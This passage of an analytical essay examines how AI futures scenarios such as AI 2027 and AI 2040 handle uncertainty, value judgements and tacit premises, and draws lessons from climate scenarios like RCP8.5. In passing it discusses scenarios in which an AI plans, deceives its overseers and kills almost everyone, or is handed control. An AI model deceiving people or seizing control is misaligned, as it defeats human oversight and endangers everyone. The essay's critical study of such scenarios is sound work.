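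A scenario with rival endings can show a range of outcomes if the endings differ on what people dispute. The endings of AI 2027 split only at a vote, so they don't help a reader who doubts the two years of events before it.

An author who combined the three methods and estimated the chance that none of her endings happens would give readers most of what Jeffrey wanted. The AI 2040 team came fairly close by publishing odds, though it left them out of the story. An author who did all this would still have to decide which uncertainties to mention, as must anyone who writes a government risk assessment. The philosophical argument therefore gives no reason to trust a well-hedged scenario less than other advice about an uncertain future.

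A single year in a title is harder to defend, because the author has to consider whether it would be worse to be too early or too late. A date that is too early may lead governments to rush into bad policies and later ignore better warnings, while one that is too late may leave them no time to prepare. Two authors with identical beliefs could reasonably choose different years. A range of years would let readers weigh the two errors for themselves. Rudner thought objectivity requires at least being precise about the value judgements an inquiry involves, and an author could meet that standard by explaining her choice of date.

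### Choosing a question and judging an answer

Even supporters of the value-free ideal let values guide the choice of a research problem. A toxicologist who studies dioxins because her father died of cancer hasn't slanted her results by doing so. Likewise, the AI Futures Project isn't biased just because it chose to write about losing control of AI instead of about AI in schools.

The distinction is harder to maintain for scenarios. A study of dioxins implies nothing about mercury, but readers of a story about the world's future may assume that whatever it leaves out is unlikely. When the Centre for Future Generations left out a future with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse, because misuse mattered more to policy, it was choosing which question to ask. Its readers could easily mistake that choice for a finding about how dangerous open models are. Authors can prevent this by saying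 which futures they left out as improbable and which as less relevant.

### Tacit premises about AI

Some premises are so basic that an author doesn't think to give them a probability. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for such premises in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found in two academic databases in September 2024. They report that many of the papers treat AI as a rival to humans, generalise from test scores to overall ability, and calculate the odds of catastrophe. A considerable share define dangerous AI by traits such as consciousness, and almost none discuss the chips, money and politics that AI depends on.

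The search took place before AI 2027 came out and covered only peer-reviewed work, so the findings may not apply to the best-known scenarios.

**Intelligence as a single scale.** Aschenbrenner clearly treats intelligence this way when he describes AI progressing from preschooler to high-school student to PhD. AI 2027 does so less clearly. Its Agent-3 programs better than any human months before another model becomes the best AI researcher, and 200,000 copies of Agent-3 make algorithms improve only four times as fast. The usual definition of superintelligence doesn't require a single scale, only that AI beat the best humans at nearly every task.

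The race ending of AI 2027 depends on the premise that AI is an agent with goals. AI 2027 argues for this premise at length and cites experiments on real models. A reader may find the argument weak, but can't fairly call the premise unstated. The story doesn't require the AI to be conscious, because an AI that plans and deceives would be equally dangerous without consciousness.

The criticism that scenarios portray technology as driving itself mostly doesn't apply to AI 2027, which estimates the number of smuggled chips and each country's share of computing power, and has a vote that decides the ending. In AI 2040, governments delay superintelligence by a decade. But Bareis and colleagues also criticize the papers for not starting from constraints such as financial bubbles, inflation and the cost of climate change, and AI 2027 has no major shock of that kind either.

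The premise that a state acts as one person is perhaps the least examined in these scenarios, and the review doesn't list it. In AI 2027, Americans disagree constantly, right up to the committee's 6–4 vote, while China mostly acts as a unit. American authors naturally know more about disputes in Washington than in Beijing. But a rival shown without internal disputes looks more determined than it may be, which makes a race seem harder to avoid.

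**What counts as a good ending.** In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a "techno-utopian" approach dominates research on existential risk. This approach defines the risk as the loss of an enormous amount of future value, based on ethical assumptions that most people don't share. The criticism hardly applies to the race ending of AI 2027, because people can object to the death of almost everyone without holding an unusual moral theory. It applies more to endings that authors present as hopeful, such as the handover of control to AI in AI 2040.

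Scenarios also contain a premise about how disasters happen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. AI 2027 shows the first kind. A reader who expects the second would look for different warning signs and probably wouldn't centre policy on control of the leading AI.

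Bareis and colleagues also raise a problem for Jeffrey by arguing that numerical estimates seem objective and make their authors look like experts who can calculate the future. If so, the probabilities that were supposed to let readers decide for themselves may instead persuade them to defer to the author. This is a good reason to publish wide ranges and say whose they are, but not to go back to words like "likely", because an author who uses them makes the same judgement and gives readers less to check.

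### The premises of sceptics

Sceptical accounts rest on the same kind of premises. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will remain a tool for the foreseeable future and that earlier technologies are the best guide to how quickly it will spread. They argue for these premises openly, as the AI 2027 team does for its own, and use evidence from factories and hospitals.

Other sceptics offer less argument for their views. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and says that the idea depends on "dubious assumptions" about intelligence, technology and society. But it also assumes that physical limits would constrain a superintelligence and that "multiple natural checkpoints" would give researchers chances to reduce the risk. The checkpoints would help only if AI develops slowly enough for people to notice them and companies are willing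 to stop at them.

Bareis and colleagues also rely on premises. They write that resources spent on one possible future are inevitably taken from another future or from a present problem. This must be true of a fixed budget, but in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe didn't make people less concerned about immediate harms. Bareis and colleagues also say that longtermism values future people above those alive today. Most longtermists would say that they value each life equally and that far more people could live in the future.

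The review finds that many papers defend their assumptions badly, and concludes that the futures they describe are "wishful worries" rather than plausible ones. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a poorly defended assumption can still be true. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2026) applies philosophical analysis to the sceptics' arguments.

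Some critics would say that this scrutiny of individual premises misses the larger point. *The Stories We Govern By* uses the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's idea of "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of the future that shape what institutions fund and regulate, and asks which groups' values these visions reflect. That question is useful for any influential scenario, but we can't tell from the answer whether the scenario's predictions are wrong.

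### What climate researchers learned

Climate researchers have dealt with these problems for much longer than writers on AI. In 2015, Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired the IPCC's group on reducing emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed that assessors stop claiming neutrality and act as mapmakers. They rejected the idea that politicians should simply choose a goal and experts should find the best way to reach it, because learning what a policy involves can change people's minds about the goal. For example, someone who supports a strict temperature limit may reconsider after learning that one way to meet it would use farmland for energy crops and make food more expensive.

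Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want assessors to describe several pathways, each with its costs, side effects and disputed values, and let the public compare them. Assessors would still choose which pathways to describe, so they would need critics with other values to propose the missing ones. The AI 2040 team's comparison of Plans A to D does this on a small scale, but the same team chose every plan.

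The climate field also shows how a scenario can acquire a meaning its designers never gave it. Around 2011, climate modellers adopted four standard pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100, without assigning them probabilities. They named the highest one RCP8.5, after the 8.5 watts of extra energy per square metre that the planet would be absorbing by then.

Many researchers, officials and journalists nevertheless described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new climate policies. The climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading in *Nature* in 2020. They wrote that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and would require people to burn about five times as much coal by 2100. They expected existing policies to lead to about 3°C of warming, whereas RCP8.5 implied nearly 5°C. Using the neutral-sounding label "business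 as usual" for RCP8.5 presented an extreme case as the default.

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 in a reply the same year, arguing that total emissions since 2005 had stayed close to the pathway and that it remained useful for planning to mid-century. Both sides may be right, since a scenario that is a good guide for 20 years can still be a poor one for 80.

In 2021 the IPCC said that such high emissions had a low likelihood, given recent changes in the energy sector, but it kept using high-emissions scenarios to study severe warming. The researchers who designed the scenarios for the next generation of climate models have since judged such emissions implausible and chosen a lower pathway as their new high-end scenario.
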